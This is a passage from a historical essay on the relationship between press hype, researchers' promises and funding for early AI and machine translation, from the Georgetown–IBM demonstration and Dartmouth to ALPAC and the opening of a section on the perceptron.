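Martin's sources are mainly newspapers. Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, studied *Scientific American* and the British *New Scientist*, in which researchers wrote for scientists and engineers outside their own fields. They found 1,240 articles on AI and related subjects, such as cybernetics, through *Scientific American*'s index, and about 600 more by going through every issue of *New Scientist* from its first, in 1956, to 1975. They chose about 100 highly relevant articles from each magazine for close reading.

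They found that writers constantly borrowed terms from the study of people and animals. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that computer engineers had copied their own brains without realizing it. The mathematician John Kemeny, who hired McCarthy at Dartmouth, wrote in 1955 that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between a human being and a machine. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report on a robot with a sense of touch.

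Writers also presented AI's shortcomings as problems that would soon be solved. A 1960 article suggested that the field might help find a cure for cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be regarded as an error in a control system. In 1964 William Glanville was confident that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, was more careful in 1972. He doubted that any one technique would transform computer chess, but thought better ways to represent chess knowledge could have great consequences.

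Only some of these forecasts were hype. Several cities put their traffic signals under central computer control well before 1984, and Michie promised very little. Natale and Ballatore set these differences aside because they think scholars should study true and false beliefs about technology in the same way. This approach is sensible for studying how a story spreads, but it cannot show whether the magazines misled anyone.

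Natale and Ballatore's most original argument is that criticism helped keep the thinking machine in public view. They found critics almost from the beginning, whereas in the conventional history early success produced hype and criticism came only after disappointment. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would fill a skyscraper and need the power of Niagara Falls to run it and the water to cool it. Natale and Ballatore compare AI with parapsychology, the study of supposed paranormal abilities, in which believers and skeptics keep the debate going by arguing with each other.

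Criticism was common in the magazines, but that doesn't show that it increased interest in AI. One could test this by comparing the amount of coverage before and after a prominent attack, such as the one the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1965. An essay in The Public Interest gave a simpler explanation for the flood of writing on minds and machines, which was that computers kept becoming more complex and people felt they had to consider the old question again with each advance.

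Natale and Ballatore selected the most relevant articles and found their patterns in that selection, so they can show that the patterns existed but not how common they were. They rejected *Communications of the ACM* and *Popular Mechanics* because they found too little relevant material there, but that scarcity could be evidence that professional computer scientists and amateur mechanics were reading little about thinking machines.

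### Journalists or researchers?

In a 1993 paper, Martin argued that journalists created the idea of the "awesome thinking machine" through misleading metaphors and technical exaggeration, while computer scientists tried to correct them. Natale and Ballatore object that she ignores the researchers who also promoted the idea.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different people in different years. ENIAC's builders had made a calculator, and several of them told the press so. A decade later, AI researchers were trying to build machines that could think, so they had little reason to discourage the phrase "thinking machine". A mathematician who objected to "electronic brain" in 1946 and a researcher who wrote about learning machines in 1960 could both have been describing their work honestly.

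Martin blames journalists too much, since her own evidence includes the British press release about an "Automatic Brain". But Natale and Ballatore's examples support their claim about AI researchers less well than one would expect. Walter and Kemeny were not AI researchers, and the articles about the robot's feelings and the cure for cancer were anonymous. Their evidence better supports a broader claim, that scientists in neighboring fields made the thinking machine respectable. Kemeny could offer readers an argument, which a headline about Einstein could not. Newspapers had made "electronic brain" a household phrase by then, and in 1958 they gave the perceptron, an early neural network, similar treatment.

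Neither study examines a funding decision. Natale and Ballatore accept that the conventional story of rise and fall fits the history of research funding, but they find that the image of the thinking machine remained popular when funding fell. If so, the image's popularity alone was not enough to sustain funding.

### IBM's retreat from AI

The image of the computer as a thinking machine may have led IBM to stop funding AI research. The company had supported AI from the start. Nathaniel Rochester, the chief designer of its 701 computer, was one of the four applicants for the Dartmouth grant, and IBM researchers wrote programs that played checkers and chess and proved theorems in geometry. According to the usual account, publicity about this work frightened customers with the idea of an electronic brain, so around 1960 IBM gave up AI and began to stress that computers do only what people tell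 them to do.

Much of the evidence comes from John McCarthy, who recalled a "purge of artificial intelligence at IBM" in 1959 in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989). He said the company officially did no more AI until 1983. He blamed a philosopher who thought AI could never work, but said there was "allegedly" also a public relations reason, because IBM thought machines as smart as people were bad for its image. McCarthy had been a summer employee and consultant at IBM, not a manager, and he advised his interviewer to ask Rochester and others exactly what had happened.

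McCarthy returned to the subject in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), describing IBM's attitude to AI as "actual hostility". He recalled that the company had stopped using the word "computer", perhaps as early as 1955, and talked of data processing machines instead because that term would frighten customers less. He said only that IBM ended its AI research after "somehow" concluding in 1959 that AI was a bad idea.

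McCarthy gave a reason to be careful about joining these memories into one story, in which frightened customers first changed IBM's language and then ended its research. After reading the transcript of the 1989 interview, McCarthy (1990) wrote to the institute that some of his answers had been "too sketchy". He warned that readers might think he had connected two matters when he had merely changed the subject.

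IBM's cautious vocabulary is better documented, but it came before the AI research it supposedly helped to end. In the *Daily Mail*, Barber (1954) called the IBM 701 the world's greatest electronic brain and noted that its official name was "electronic data processing machine". In an advertisement from the same year, reproduced in History of Information's *IBM Promotes "Fact-Finding Machines"*, IBM called itself a producer of "Electronic Accounting Machines". Rochester did not set up his research group until 1955, so publicity about the group cannot explain these names. They may reflect unease about earlier headlines, or simply IBM's long experience of selling office equipment.

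IBM did not consistently avoid comparing computers to brains, either. An undated advertisement in the Computer History Museum's *International Business Machines magazine advertisements* is titled "A 'giant brain' that's strictly business". In *The Brain Builders*, Time's profile of the company, IBM's president Thomas Watson Jr. spoke of using electric energy "in the place of brain power".

There is better evidence that the industry as a whole was worried. Penn State reports research by Yood on the anxiety that "giant brains" caused in the 1950s. In one cartoon, a boss tells an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think because it has an electronic brain for that. Business machine makers responded to this anxiety with a large public relations campaign that included testimony before Congress. This supports the claim that customers' fears affected what companies said about computers,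 but it doesn't show that those fears affected which research the companies funded.

The National Research Council reports that an internal IBM document of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. It gives no source for the document and does not mention customers. It also reports that work on checkers and chess continued, whereas McCarthy remembered that all the AI work had ended. In the 1970s an IBM group under Frederick Jelinek did important research on statistical speech recognition. IBM therefore seems to have given up a broad program and the name "artificial intelligence" but kept working on some of the problems that AI researchers cared about.

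The projects were also small. McCarthy recalled teams of two or three people without computers of their own. A company can end work on that scale because one senior person doubts it, so the skeptical philosopher may be enough to explain why the projects ended. Public discussion continued despite IBM's silence. In October 1964 *Fortune*, a magazine for the kind of executive who bought IBM's machines, published Gilbert Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?*

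Customers' unease is a good explanation for IBM's sales language and a possible one for its decision about research. The evidence so far for the second explanation is a claim by a man who was not present when the decision was made, and he qualified it with "allegedly." The internal document from about 1960 could settle the matter if it survives and gives its author's reasons.

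## Promises made directly to funders, 1955–1972

The people who approved the largest early AI grants dealt with the researchers in person, and their files record some of what AI's founders promised in private.

### The Dartmouth proposal

By June 1955, John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, had approached the Rockefeller Foundation about a summer meeting on machine intelligence. In the written request of August 31, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to bring ten people together for two months. They listed seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and creativity. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one problem if a carefully selected group worked on it for a summer.

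They admitted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain. But they thought the main obstacle was that nobody could yet write programs that made full use of the machines. This made the request look cheap, since the foundation would be paying for people to think and not for a new computer. Most of the $13,500 was for six salaries of $1,200, two graduate students at $700 each, and travel and rent. (The items in the budget actually add up to $13,000.)

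The applicants' individual research plans, which appeared in the proposal a few pages after their joint promise, were much more cautious. Shannon noted that people discussing machine intelligence often thought of advanced activities such as proving theorems or playing chess, and he proposed to start with simple environments instead. Minsky called his own method "very tentative". Rochester wanted to write a program that showed originality. He thought two approaches would probably succeed eventually, but said it was not clear "how many years or generations" they would take.

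### What the foundation's officers doubted

The foundation's officers also had doubts, which Penn (2023) quotes from its archives in *Animo nullius*. Warren Weaver, who directed the foundation's work in the natural sciences, privately told his colleague Robert Morison in June 1955 that he was "very doubtful" the foundation should do anything about the idea. Weaver had written a book with Shannon in 1949, so Shannon's name may have won the applicants a hearing, but Weaver was still doubtful.

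Morison thought that mathematical theories of the brain were still "pre-Newtonian" and questioned whether a seminar was the right way to make discoveries. He urged the organizers to invite psychologists, "if only for the purpose of keeping the group from speculating too wildly", but none took part. Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. At about $1,500 a week, this was nearly the rate the applicants had requested, so he mainly shortened the meeting.

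None of these remarks mentions newspapers or public interest in thinking machines. Penn suggests that the foundation had a political motive, to enlist academics in promoting American dominance over the Soviet Union. That may help explain why it was open to unusual research, but the officers' recorded doubts were about the science. Morison and Weaver also had experience of the subject, having already funded research by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that led to his book *Cybernetics*. This background is enough to explain a small, speculative grant for related work.

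The historian Ronald Kline used unpublished archives to study the meeting's origins in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011). According to Penn's summary of his work, some participants dropped out or left after a day, and their research interests had little in common. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy also recalled no real joint work and doubted that the organizers had spent all the money. The foundation had approved the grant in under four months, but by then most people had made other plans for the summer. McCarthy also misremembered the amount requested as $15,000, so the founders' later accounts need checking.

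### Artificial intelligence as a brand

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly out of frustration. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title that did not suggest machine intelligence. Many of the papers they received struck McCarthy as pedestrian, so for the summer meeting he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". McCarthy later said, in a remark Haigh quotes in his lecture, that he also wanted to escape the word "cybernetics" so that he would not have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

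Haigh, who views AI as a brand, puts more weight on money. He thinks most academic fields are partly brands, so he does not mean the word as an insult. In his account, the AI brand sold research projects to funding agencies, and laboratories and degree programs to students. In Communications of the ACM he goes further, saying that researchers invented the brand to win funding for the Dartmouth workshop.

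The Rockefeller records give this last claim little support. If McCarthy had wanted a label to please the foundation, "cybernetics" would have been a reasonable choice, because the foundation had already paid for Wiener's work. Morison also wrote of "mathematical models for thought" in his reply instead of using the new name, and he offered just over half the money requested.

The name "artificial intelligence" seems to have been more useful after the Dartmouth meeting. In the spring of 1958, McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, who ran MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, that they wanted to start an AI laboratory. McCarthy recalled that Wiesner responded enthusiastically "rather than with a blank stare", and credited the Dartmouth meeting for this. That conversation was enough to get them two programmers, a secretary and six graduate students by September.

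But researchers could get military money without calling their work "artificial intelligence". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called theirs "complex information processing" for several years, while the Air Force supported it through the RAND Corporation. Unlike most of the others at Dartmouth, they had a program that produced results. Ray Solomonoff, another participant, wrote that this program, the Logic Theorist, had solved "the demo to sponsor problem", meaning the need to show funders that an idea could work.

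### How ARPA chose its laboratories

Haigh reports that ARPA's computing office chose groups without formal competition and did not require them to commit to specific deliverables. Licklider went back to MIT to run Project MAC, which ARPA funded and which had absorbed Minsky's AI group. He then returned to ARPA for a second term as director. Haigh calls the arrangement "a little too cozy by modern standards". He adds that ARPA's methods were spectacularly successful in other parts of computing, including graphics and the network that became the Internet.

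Until the early 1970s, according to a history that Penn quotes, essentially all of ARPA's AI grants went to MIT and Stanford, where McCarthy had moved in 1962. Carnegie Mellon, where Simon and Newell worked, received substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s, but MIT, Stanford and the nearby Stanford Research Institute still received more than 70 percent of the agency's AI money between 1970 and 1980. The sociologist James Fleck argued in 1982 that this near-monopoly on military funding, and on the rare computers it bought, explained why the same four men dominated the field for so long.

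The amounts are less certain than the recipients. Penn reports that the AI group at MIT had an annual budget "purported to be in the millions" less than ten years after Dartmouth, but his source is a general history published in 1993. The National Research Council's figures for Project MAC suggest a smaller sum of about $770,000 a year, a third of $2.3 million. Even that annual sum was about a hundred times the entire Rockefeller grant.

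Researchers still had to make promises to keep this money. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Stanford in the 1970s, remembered "a web of increasing exaggeration", in a passage that Garvey quotes. In his account, researchers had promised ARPA far too much, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". This resembles the promise–requirement cycle, but without the newspapers. Promises grew even though ARPA asked for few fixed results, because without milestones an official had little to go on except the researchers' reputation and their account of what would come next. Congress and the agency tightened these terms in the early 1970s.

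Moravec was recalling the period years later and does not say which proposals he had in mind. The proposals themselves would be better evidence, because one could compare what a laboratory promised ARPA in 1963 with what it promised in 1970.

### The forecasts of 1957 and 1960

The most famous promises of the period were public. On November 14, 1957, six weeks after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to improve decisions in areas such as logistics and manufacturing. Simon had prepared the talk with Newell, and the society's journal published it early in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

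Simon told the audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected their abilities to grow until, "in a visible future", they could handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
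- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about the characteristics of programs.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal that such statements were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to warn people. They wanted to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society to concern themselves" with developments they thought were a decade away.

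Simon made a broader forecast in 1960 that it would be technically possible "within the near future—much less than 25 years" to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected machines to match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information "within the next decade". As machines replaced professionals, more people would work as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and fewer as scientists and executives. He was writing for a book about what management would be like in 1985, so his readers were mainly executives and business scholars.

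In both cases Simon was mostly addressing colleagues. The 1957 talk presented the new programs as the next step for operations research. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that the field had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems. Simon and Newell even proposed a patron saint for the profession, the computer pioneer Charles Babbage, an approach suited to persuading fellow specialists to take up a method. Still, the society had close ties to the military, so some guests may have had influence over research budgets. The phrase "intellectual leaders" also suggests that Simon and Newell hoped for a wider audience, although they wrote it only after Bellman had attacked them.

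Garvey argues that the forecasts induced the newly formed ARPA to pay close attention to AI and to fund Simon, Newell and others at unprecedented levels. The order of events allows this, but ARPA did not open its computing office until more than four years after the banquet. Garvey's source is a later history, not an agency document that mentions the forecasts. If the predictions had impressed ARPA, one would also expect the men who made them to benefit first, but the early money went mainly to MIT and Stanford. Licklider's connections better explain the grants to MIT.

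The forecasts might have helped more generally by making AI seem important to officials who then funded the groups they knew. Haigh believes that the same hype raised the field's profile with military sponsors and made it a subject of public debate. This is plausible, but it would mean that the researchers' promises led to both the publicity and the funding. It would not show that the publicity caused the funding.

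### Did military aims shape the research?

Historians agree that the military funded most early American AI but disagree about how much this affected the work. Haigh sees the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted "a few buckets of money" from heavy Cold War spending to pursue their own obsessions. He cites Minsky's reported view that Defense Department money corrupted research less than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

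Paul Edwards takes the opposite view in *The Closed World* (1996), which Haigh quotes. Edwards argues that under ARPA's influence, AI became part of an impossible attempt to enclose the United States in "an impenetrable bubble of high technology". He believes military concerns with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision of interactive computing.

Penn's dissertation, *Inventing Intelligence* (2020), links the field's origins to the priorities of the US military and American business between about 1952 and 1961. His most specific example is the Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell built at RAND using ideas from Simon's theory of how organizations make decisions, such as comparing means with ends. RAND may then have had the largest computing facility in the world. Penn also reports that during the Korean War, Rochester's team at IBM "sold the idea" of automatic coding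 to management as a patriotic act.

Haigh gives good evidence of how free the researchers felt once they had the money, but less evidence of why they received it when others did not. A sponsor can shape a field just by choosing whom to fund. Edwards explains that choice better. But ARPA's military reason for funding AI does not mean that Minsky or McCarthy would have done different research for a civilian agency. Penn's example has a similar weakness. Simon had published his theory of organizations in 1947, years before he worked with Newell at RAND, so military money helped to develop an idea that already existed.

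It seems likely that ARPA paid for military reasons and that the researchers largely did what they wanted. Haigh and Edwards both explain the grants without relying on press influence. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research and development money in the 1950s, so AI researchers had few other places to seek funding.

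## Public demonstrations and the funding of machine translation, 1954–1966

Researchers in machine translation, the use of computers to translate one human language into another, made their promises in front of reporters, whereas AI's founders made many of theirs to people they knew. In New York on January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. By 1965 the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, and in 1966 a committee advised it to stop expecting useful results. Surviving records show when each agency paid, so one can follow the promise–requirement cycle stage by stage.

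### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, had organized the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in June 1952, as a skeptic, but left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. Dostert was a friend of IBM's head, Thomas J. Watson, and IBM agreed to supply a 701 computer and a programmer, Peter Sheridan. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist who knew Russian, worked out the translation rules.

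Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs the system from press reports, Sheridan's technical account and a 1967 article by Garvin. The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, which were whole words, stems or endings. Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences carefully, and the dictionary held only the words they needed for those sentences. Most of the 60 or so sentences concerned organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes". About a dozen covered other subjects, as in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning".

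The system could choose between at most two English equivalents, and its rules used only neighboring words. The sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses.

### One sentence, step by step

Each dictionary entry could carry three code numbers. The first determined which rule the program applied. The others were signals for the rules of neighboring entries. The program handled one of the reporters' favorite sentences, *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*, as follows:

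1. *Vyelyichyina* has one equivalent, "magnitude", which the program copies.
2. *Ugla* consists of the stem *ugl-*, meaning "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. Because the stem has the code 121, the program checks the next entry for 221 (use the first meaning) or 222 (use the second). The ending *-a* carries 222, so the program chooses "angle".
3. The ending has its own rule code, 131, so the program looks back for the number 23. It finds none, so it translates the ending as "of" and puts it before the noun.
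4. The dictionary lists the whole verb *opryedyelyayetsya* as "is determined".
5. The next three words become "by the relation", "of length" and "of arc" in much the same way.
6. The preposition *k* can mean "to" or "for". It has the code 121, and the stem *radyius-* carries 221, so the program chooses "to". The ending *-u* could add a second "to", but the program finds a 23 on *k* and leaves it out.

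The result is "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius", which is clear, if a little stiff.

The program translated *k* correctly because Garvin had given the word for "radius" the code 221, which does not represent a fact about Russian grammar. Several other prepositions used the same rule, so each would take its first meaning before "radius", whether or not that meaning fit the sentence. Similarly, the program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes" depending on a code on the word before it, and "Vladimir" had the code for "appears". The Russian for "Vladimir is the director" can use the same verb, but even with "director" in the dictionary, the program would have written that Vladimir "appears".

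Garvin pointed out that adding nouns to the dictionary would have let the program translate more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But Hutchins found that the codes for the other sentences were made for the demonstration and offered no way to cover Russian in general. At the demonstration, Dostert predicted that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which meant only about 17 times as many rules for 80 times the vocabulary.

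### What the newspapers printed

The *New York Times* and other major newspapers put the demonstration on their front pages, and European papers covered it too. Headlines included "Electronic brain translates Russian". Many reporters copied from IBM's press release word for word. They mostly quoted the sentences on general subjects, which readers could judge more easily than the chemistry but which gave the least evidence of what the method could do with new text.

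In the press release, Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence", between 1957 and 1959, electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM said the company would design a special translating machine that should be ready in three to five years. Earl Ubell of the *New York Herald Tribune* went further and wrote that the machine would eventually understand "taxied" and "apron" in a sentence about a woman who parks her plane and goes home to do housework. No other newspaper reported this prediction, so Hutchins thinks it was probably Ubell's own.

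The press release also contained warnings. Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. Press reports mentioned the 250 words and six rules, but few repeated the release's remark that even this small program needed two and a half times as many instructions as simulating a guided missile's flight. However, the most important prediction was Dostert's own, so journalists were not mainly to blame for the hype.

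Other researchers in the field were annoyed. Many first learned from the newspapers that Georgetown was working on translation, and they objected to announcing research that way and to demonstrating such an incomplete system.

### Who paid, and when

Georgetown received its first grant on June 29, 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration, according to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the government-commissioned review of the field. The grant was for $100,000, of which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supplied $65,000 through the National Science Foundation. Dostert (1957), in *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research*, confirms that until then the work had continued only "on a very limited scale". Hutchins is roughly right about the amounts the CIA gave, about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million, but wrong to call the money the "immediate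 result" of the demonstration.

*Machine Translation* (Borel, 1960), a CIA official's statement to a congressional committee, helps to explain the delay. The agency had been interested since 1951, and its representatives had attended the 1952 conference. It considered machine translation highly desirable but wanted an organization with broader responsibilities to take the lead. In early 1955 it asked the Defense Department about one of Dostert's proposals. Defense officials replied that they could not authorize any funds, but would be very interested "once its feasibility has been firmly established". The demonstration a year earlier had evidently not convinced them, although according to the press release the experimenters considered feasibility "definitely established".

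The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, finally reached an agreement with the National Science Foundation in early 1956. In the passages of his letter that Borel quoted to Congress, Dulles gave three reasons: national security required early access to Soviet scientific literature, lowering language barriers might promote peace, and "leaders in electronic research" had assured him that technical problems need not hold up the work. He mentioned neither the demonstration nor the newspapers in those passages. Dulles had also been a good friend of Dostert's since the war.

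Georgetown's grant was one of many. According to ALPAC, the Air Force spent $9.6 million on machine translation and related work between 1956 and 1965, nearly half of the government's total. The National Science Foundation spent $6.6 million of its own money, the Army and the CIA about $1.3 million each, and the Navy nearly $1 million. Hutchins (1996) argues that only $12–13 million of the total paid for translation research in the United States, because much of the Air Force's money went to computer equipment and some grants supported other work.

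### Programs in the Soviet Union and elsewhere

The demonstration had a clearer effect in Moscow. Dimitrij Panov, who directed the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, visited IBM's headquarters in early 1954 and apparently saw the system. That October he wrote a survey of machine translation. According to Hutchins, the survey prompted the KGB to support research at a Moscow computing institute. The institute's team began trials on its new BESM computer in late 1955, with a dictionary of 952 English words. Unlike Garvin, the team recorded whether each word was a noun, verb or adjective, which made the system much easier to extend.

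In 1956 the Soviet institute announced its results and acknowledged a connection with the Georgetown experiment. Dostert wrote that this announcement was "not unrelated to a renewal of interest and support" in the United States. If so, the demonstration helped bring in American money indirectly, by encouraging a rival. But he gives no month for the announcement, which may have come after Dulles's letter of February 1956. Even without publicity, the Cold War would have encouraged both governments to invest. In *The forgetting and rediscovery of soviet machine translation*, Gordin describes the two countries as investing in explicit competition.

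Hutchins also credits the demonstration with stimulating new research at MIT, the University of Washington, Cambridge, Milan and elsewhere. This is partly an overstatement, since he reports that MIT and the University of Washington had begun work on machine translation before 1954.

### From promise to requirement

With its new grant, Georgetown hired more than twenty researchers. According to Hutchins, they examined the 1954 coding for a few months and decided not to continue with it. Several groups then tried different methods, and the university eventually adopted one that analyzed the grammar of whole sentences.

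Borel said that the CIA wanted a usable product, even if the translations fell well short of perfect, and he told Congress in 1960 that the agency was very pleased with Georgetown's progress. By then the project had processed about 500,000 words of Russian chemistry. But when it tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the computer's output, a step called post-editing. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. The CIA's support ended in 1963, four years after the latest date in Dostert's forecast.

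### The ALPAC committee

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise the foundation, the Defense Department and the CIA. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under J. R. Pierce, who later wrote a letter attacking speech recognition. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The others included a linguist, a psychologist and an AI researcher.

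The committee decided that such research could be justified either as good science relevant to an agency's mission or as a likely source of practical benefits. The agencies had mainly wanted practical benefits, so the committee examined the government's whole need for translation and found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

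ALPAC then compared the Air Force's computer system, whose output people post-edited, with human translation:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force computer with post-editing | $36 (Russian words) | 109 days on average |
| Air Force's own translators | $40 (Russian words) | not given |
| Outside contractors | $33 (Russian words) | usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
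| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 (English words) | 50 pages in 15 days |

The last price is not strictly comparable, because an English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, but the difference in word count is too small to explain the price gap. Most of the delay came from post-editing, production and documents waiting between steps, rather than from the computer.

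To assess quality, the committee cited a study in which people read different translations of the same Russian documents. Readers of uncorrected computer output in physics worked 21 percent more slowly than readers of human translations and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension. Readers of post-edited output were still 11 percent slower and scored 13 percent lower. Science editors also preferred the Joint Publications Research Service's translations to the Air Force's, but they compared only five of each, and the committee admitted that the difference could be due to chance.

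The committee also printed four computer translations of a Russian article about space biology. A system based on Georgetown's research translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "sea pigs", as "the maritime piglets". The committee then printed eleven sentences that it attributed to the 1954 experiment, such as "TNT is produced from coal". It remarked that these older translations were more readable and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that this compared systems for general text with a demonstration built for a few chosen sentences. He is right that the comparison is weak evidence of technical progress or its absence, but the demonstration's organizers had presented it as evidence of what would soon be possible.

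The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending on practical improvements, such as faster production, better ways to measure quality and computer-made glossaries for human translators. In one German test, translators without such a glossary took 66 percent longer on average. The committee also recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, "as science", without judging it by its foreseeable contribution to translation.

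### What ended and what survived

Much of the decline in funding came before the report, although the usual account, given in Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, is that funding "was abruptly cancelled" after it. Nelson (1967) noted in *Science* that the sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and reducing funds for four or five years. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. Budgets did not fall steadily, however. The Air Force's spending dropped from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $0.6 million in 1962, then rose to $2 million in 1964, the year its own system came into full use.

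According to Hutchins, some research continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Georgetown's system remained in use at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 16 to 20 scientists regularly read its uncorrected translations. An Oak Ridge official told Nelson that they were satisfied, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". The translations cost as much as human ones but arrived much sooner. Research also continued in Europe and Japan, but the report made it harder to restart work in the United States, where Hutchins says interest in machine translation became almost shameful.

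### Did ALPAC demand results too soon?

Hutchins agrees with the committee that machine translation in the 1960s was poor and that computational linguistics needed more basic research. He mainly criticizes it for considering only the US government's need to read Russian, ignoring other languages and the needs of international business. One could also object that the committee judged machine translation only on its practical benefits, and so gave up after a few years on research that might take decades.

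The committee could fairly reply that it had judged the research by the purpose for which the agencies had paid. It also wanted long-term research to continue under the name of computational linguistics, for which Pierce recommended $2.5–3 million a year at four or five centers. That was more than the average of about $2 million a year that the government had been spending on machine translation and related subjects. Officials at the National Academy had asked Pierce for the figure because they feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to cut computational linguistics too.

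But the committee weakened its case for separating linguistic science from practical translation projects by crediting attempts at machine translation with helping to revolutionize linguistics, for instance by revealing how many ordinary sentences are grammatically ambiguous. If practical projects had produced those discoveries, ending the projects might also slow the science.

Defenders of machine translation did not help their case by making new promises. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson that freely usable machine translation would arrive "within 4 to 5 years", almost the same prediction Dostert had made thirteen years earlier. The committee's skepticism came partly from within the field. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's research, expected fully automatic translation to become possible one day, but agreed with Pierce that machine translation was then useless without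 post-editing.

### Did publicity bring the money or take it away?

The four tests for press influence give a mixed result. On timing, the publicity came before Georgetown's grant but after the CIA had become interested. At the 1952 conference, a Defense Department official had already said that his department and other agencies would probably fund projects.

The officials also had better sources than newspapers. The CIA had Dostert's proposals, and its director, Allen Dulles, knew him personally. According to IBM's press release, "government officials and others in Washington" had tried out the translation rules by hand, using cards, before Sheridan programmed them. The reasons Dulles gave on record were Soviet science and expert advice. The Defense Department turned Dostert down a year after the front-page stories.

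MIT received $18,700 from the National Science Foundation in October 1954, twenty months before Georgetown received anything. Harvard later received about $1.26 million through the foundation, compared with roughly $1.7 million for Georgetown from all sources. Neither MIT nor Harvard had staged a public demonstration like Dostert's, so a research group did not need its own publicity to get money. The stories about Georgetown may still have helped the whole field, and MIT's grant, which came nine months after the demonstration, is the most likely example. A note in the foundation's files that mentioned the coverage would make this much more convincing.

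Publicity also seems to have played a minor part in the cuts. ALPAC's arguments about cost, quality and the supply of translators would have been just as strong without the press coverage of the 1954 demonstration at IBM's headquarters. The demonstration did give the committee an embarrassing comparison, and Macdonald admitted that exaggerated claims had turned many people against machine translation. But Georgetown, which had made the most famous claims, lost its funding three years before the report appeared, after its translations proved slower and more expensive than human ones.

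## Publicity and rivalry over neural networks: the perceptron, 1958–1969

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. The Office of Naval Research had been funding the work for a year when it presented the perceptron to reporters in July 1958. Georgetown's translation project, by contrast, had appeared in the newspapers more than two years before it received its first grant. Reporters wrote about the perceptron as excitedly as they ever had about ENIAC. By the end of the 1960s, most of the engineers who had taken up neural networks had abandoned them, and many people have since blamed the publicity.

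Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) reconstructs the dispute over the perceptron from papers of the time and interviews with participants. Those interviewed included Marvin Minsky, Rosenblatt's chief critic, and two officials who had worked at the Office of Naval Research. Rosenblatt had died in a sailing accident in 1971.

### How a perceptron learns

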